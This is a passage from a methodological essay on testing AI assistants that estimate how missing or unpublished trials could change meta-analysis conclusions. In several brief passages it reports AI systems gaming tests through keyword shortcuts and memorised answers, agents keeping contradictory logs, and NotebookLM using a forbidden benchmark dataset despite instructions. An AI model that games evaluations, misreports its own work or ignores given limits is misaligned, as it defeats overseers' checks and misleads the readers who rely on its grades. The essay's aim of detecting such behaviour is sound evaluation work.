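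Missing-evidence tests can also use twins if the twins differ in something the assistant can see. In the earlier two-trial example, the unreported trials have 400 participants, and their average effect would have to be below 0.10 to bring the pooled effect below 0.20. In a twin where they have 40 participants, their average effect would have to be below −0.80. The assistant should grade the risk "low" in the twin, and it fails the test if it gives the same refusal in both cases.

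Complete sets of pre-registered studies are another source of low-risk cases. The 28 sets of registered replications mentioned earlier would be a good place to start.

An assistant could pass this part by learning to answer "low" whenever the word "preregistered" appears. That would be a mistake in economics, where many preregistered results are still missing years later. The test should include some economics literatures with missing results, and some complete sets of results with the word "preregistered" removed.

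### Evidence that came out later

Testers could use regulators' files to test the assistant on real gaps in the published evidence. They would show it only the journal articles on a drug, ask for a grade, and compare its forecast with the regulator's full data. The FDA's data on 16 antidepressants are already available, as are the recalculated meta-analyses for nine other drugs. At a threshold of 0.20, vilazodone's result would count as a changed conclusion.

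The choice of outcome can make this test useless. Every significant benefit in the nine-drug set stayed significant when the missing evidence was added, so an assistant that always put the risk of losing significance at zero would get a perfect Brier score. Adding reboxetine and oseltamivir would include some conclusions that did change, but too many famous cases would favor assistants that overestimate the risk. The tests could instead use effect-size thresholds, fixed in advance, for every drug in a defined group. Language models have also been trained on plenty of text about all of these drugs, a problem discussed below.

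A slower approach is to grade today's conclusions and wait to see whether updates change them. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews published in 2010. By June 2017, 293 had an update with a new search. Of the 204 updated reviews that pooled results for a main outcome, 8 (4%) changed their conclusion. At that rate, testers would have to follow about 1,700 reviews for around seven years to see 20 changed conclusions.

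Many of the forecasts in such a test would also be trivial, since 111 of the 204 updates added no trials to the main meta-analysis. An update can change a conclusion because of research that began after the assistant gave its grade, so testers should recalculate each result with only the studies that had finished by the date of the assistant's search.

*Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) used a similar design on Cochrane reviews from 1998 and looked for factors that predicted a change in conclusions. A simple rule based on such factors would be another baseline for an assistant to beat.

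Researchers have already tested human grades this way. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015) compared how often effect estimates stayed stable with how often people who produce and use reviews expected them to. Across 160 bodies of evidence, estimates graded "high" were less stable than expected, and those graded "low" or "insufficient" were much more stable. *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* used later Cochrane updates and reported a more favorable result for the top grade, but found that moderate and lower grades may be equally prone to instability. These grades cover the certainty of evidence as a whole, so a grade for missing evidence alone could do better. Still, the results show that a respected scale can be used for years while its lower levels mean something different from what readers assume.

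Forecasts about individual conclusions have worked better. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* used the eventual updates of nine reviews to check earlier judgements about which of their conclusions were still valid and which were out of date. It found evidence that the judgements had predictive value. This result is only mildly encouraging, because signs of new research may be easier to find than signs of an unpublished result.

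### Checking the account of the search

Testers can check the factual entries in the record right away. They can run the assistant through software that logs every request, every refusal by a website and every file opened, and compare the log with what the assistant reports. They should count false statements, such as claiming to have searched a database it never searched, and omissions, such as not mentioning a publisher that blocked it.

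The log must be outside the assistant's control, since agents in the PARIS system kept records that contradicted each other. Even then, a log shows only that the assistant opened a paper, not that it used the paper properly. An assistant can also pass the audit after a terrible search if it describes the search honestly.

Testers can check an assistant's list of unopened papers by running the same question with and without a library login. In the plume experiment, Codex found 40 extra articles when it had a login. A good record from its run without a login would have included many of them, or at least shown that Codex couldn't reach a publisher with many relevant articles. If the login changes the conclusion, testers can also check whether the assistant's grade in the run without a login reflected that risk.

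Several things could distort the comparison. A browser may still hold an old session, so Al Kalbani and colleagues cleared cookies before the runs without a login. The run with a login can also miss articles, which makes it an imperfect reference. Two runs can differ by chance, so testers should repeat each condition several times and check whether the difference between conditions exceeds the usual difference between runs under the same condition.

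Repeated runs also measure consistency. If an assistant grades the same conclusion "low" in seven runs out of ten and refuses in the other three, two of those runs picked at random will agree 53% of the time. Testers should repeat the whole process and then repeat only the grading on a fixed set of papers, to find out whether the search or the grading causes the variation.

An assistant can be perfectly consistent without assessing the evidence, by always giving a risk of 20%. When runs are inconsistent, averaging their forecasts partly helps, because the averaged forecast never has a worse Brier score than the runs do on average. For example, if one run gives 10% and another 50%, the averaged forecast is 30%. If the conclusion changes, that forecast scores 0.49, while the two runs average 0.53 (lower is better). If the conclusion holds, the scores are 0.09 and 0.13.

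*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an existing benchmark, tests whether agents can estimate how much they have missed. It uses 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine learning. Each agent saw only a document's abstract and had to search for the other passages. In a separate step, models saw a set of retrieved passages and estimated what share of the document they covered. Four of the six models were less accurate than always guessing the average share would have been. All six tended to overestimate coverage when the passages covered almost none of the document.

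A statistical correction turned the estimates into ranges that contained the truth 90% of the time, but even the best model's ranges extended about 38 percentage points on either side. An estimate of 50% would become a range from 12% to 88%. The models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and current ones may do much better. Their answers were also checked against a known total, which is seldom available for a real literature.

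Stated confidence was also unreliable in screening. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), the models that found nearly all the relevant papers often had some of the worst Brier scores. The scores improved when a second model criticised the first model's decisions. Testers could try a similar pairing for missing-evidence grades.

### Trials of readers' decisions

A well-calibrated grade can still lead readers to worse decisions. To test for this, researchers could randomly assign people to see the same answer with no disclosure, a general caveat, a list of gaps, the plain break-even sentence, or that sentence plus a grade. Each person would then make a decision, such as whether to take a drug or whether to ask for a missing paper. The questions should come from reviews where the fuller evidence is now public, so that researchers know which choice it supports.

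The share of wrong conclusions in a test can determine whether a warning appears to help. If 20 of 100 conclusions are wrong, a reader who trusts them all will be right about 80, and one who distrusts them all will be right about 20. If half are wrong, both readers score the same, so a warning that makes people suspicious of every conclusion looks harmless. Researchers should report readers' decisions separately for conclusions that held and conclusions that changed, then weight the two results by a realistic estimate of how often conclusions change.

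A trial that measures decisions needs about 350 people in each group, each making one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 60% to 70%. A single session can't show whether readers stop noticing the disclosure after a month, so at least one trial should follow regular users of an assistant.

### Models that have already seen the answers

A model that has read the full reboxetine review can appear to predict that missing trials will overturn the published result when it is only repeating what the review found. Flemyng and Lenkewitz illustrate this problem, called leakage, by comparing a medical student who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam with one who scored 68% without seeing it. Most completed reviews are public, so leakage could undermine nearly every test based on old evidence.

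In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) measured how bad the problem can be. They gave Claude Opus 5 a file of mostly genetic evidence on each of 286 drug programmes that had completed Phase II trials, and asked whether the programme went further.

| What the model saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Names and evidence | 78% |
| Names without the evidence | 84% |
| Evidence with the names replaced by codes | 53% |

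Always giving the more common answer would have scored 52%. When Brilli and Georgila asked the model to recall the recorded outcome instead of predicting it, its substantive answers matched its predictions 94% of the time. This is consistent with the model remembering outcomes but doesn't prove it, because replacing a gene's name with a code also removes biological knowledge that a model could legitimately use.

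Testers of missing-evidence grades could copy these checks. They would ask the model for the grade twice, once with real names and once with coded names, and separately ask it what the full evidence showed. They should drop any case where the model already knows the answer. Deleting the published trials to see whether the grade changes would be a poor substitute, because the deletion also changes the length and format of the prompt.

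A model can still identify a drug from its description when a code replaces its name. When Brilli and Georgila replaced gene names with descriptions of what the genes do, a model recovered the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions. "An antidepressant approved in many European countries from 1997, with most of its trial data unpublished" would identify reboxetine just as easily. An assistant also can't search the web for "Drug A", so this method works only with a closed collection of papers.

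Live search is a second way the answer can leak to the assistant. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked NotebookLM to search for articles on the plume, and it used the benchmark's public dataset despite an instruction not to. They excluded that search from their results. Testers should block access to the answer and check the logs, since an instruction alone may fail.

The safest cases are trial results and reviews that appeared after a model's training data ended. They are scarce, and each new model makes some of them unusable.

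### When nobody has the right answer

Some entries in the record can't be checked against facts, and ROB-ME ratings can't serve as the answer key because human reviewers disagree about them so often. Where testers can use outcomes, such as whether the pooled effect fell below 0.20, they should ignore the ratings. For questions of motive, such as whether investigators hid a result, they could ask several raters and record any disagreement. If three of four raters suspect that a result was hidden, a forecast of 75% would match them, but only as a forecast of their opinions.

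Completed reviews contain errors too. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes an AI system for meta-analysis, compared the studies the system chose with those in a published review. Five of the system's eight studies were in the review, a precision of 62.5%. After inspecting the differences, the developers judged seven of the eight relevant, which raised precision to 87.5%. The correction may well be right, but inspecting only the disagreements is more likely to raise a system's score than to lower it. Inspectors should also check studies on which the system and the review agree, without knowing which list came from the AI.

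Even with a perfect answer key, someone has to decide what score is good enough. Cochrane's *Recommendations and guidance on responsible AI in evidence synthesis* notes that the field has no consensus on how correct a review should be when only humans work on it, let alone with AI. An assistant that scores no better than a constant forecast clearly shouldn't show readers its grades. How much better it should score depends on what readers would do with the grades, so the reader trials should help set the required score.

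Testers will never learn the missing results for many real gaps. Suppose an assistant grades 100 conclusions, and five years later testers know the missing results for 60 of them. Of those 60 conclusions, 6 changed. Counting the other 40 as unchanged gives a rate of 6%, which makes an assistant that says "low" too often look more accurate than it is. Counting them all as changed gives 46%. Testers can therefore say only that the rate is between 6% and 46%.

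Testers can narrow the question by asking for a conditional forecast, such as the chance that the benefit will fall below 0.20 if a named trial reports by the end of 2028. They would score the forecast only if the trial reports by then. But trials that report may differ from those that never do, so good scores on the first group would be weak evidence about the second.

### Assistants tuned to the test

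Once a test becomes well known, developers will train on it. If testers always hide a fifth of the studies, an assistant can learn to report that a fifth are missing. Testers should vary the amount they hide, sometimes hide nothing, and keep part of the test secret. Thomas and Hair describe the basic precaution of keeping the data used for writing prompts separate from the data used for evaluation. Putting different reviews in each set may not be enough if those reviews include the same trials, so related reviews should stay in the same set.

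Developers should also keep whole fields out of development, because missing results don't tend in the same direction in every field. Someone other than the developer should run the final test. Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise reviewers to consider not using a tool if the claims about it rest only on the developer's validation.

### What could start now

Log audits and repeated runs could start this week, because they need only an assistant, some questions and ordinary software. Tests with and without a library login need a subscription and someone to check the papers. These tests cover the entries most ready to be shown to readers, and an assistant that fails them should not offer a grade.

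Researchers could also start hide-and-return tests now, using closed collections of papers from recent reviews, with twins and complete sets mixed in. The benchmarks above provide the necessary designs, but researchers would still have to choose thresholds, recalculate hundreds of meta-analyses and test each model for leakage, which would probably take months. They could test the plain break-even sentence with readers before any of this is done. They should test the grade itself with readers only after it has outperformed the simple program.

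Tests on future evidence will take years, which is a good reason to record forecasts early. Thomas and Hair point to a protocol for a Cochrane study that will evaluate automated methods within reviews, and missing-evidence forecasts could be added to similar studies with little extra work. The FDA has also sent letters about missing results, some of which will presumably appear. An assistant could grade the conclusions those results bear on now, and testers could keep the forecasts sealed until the results appear.
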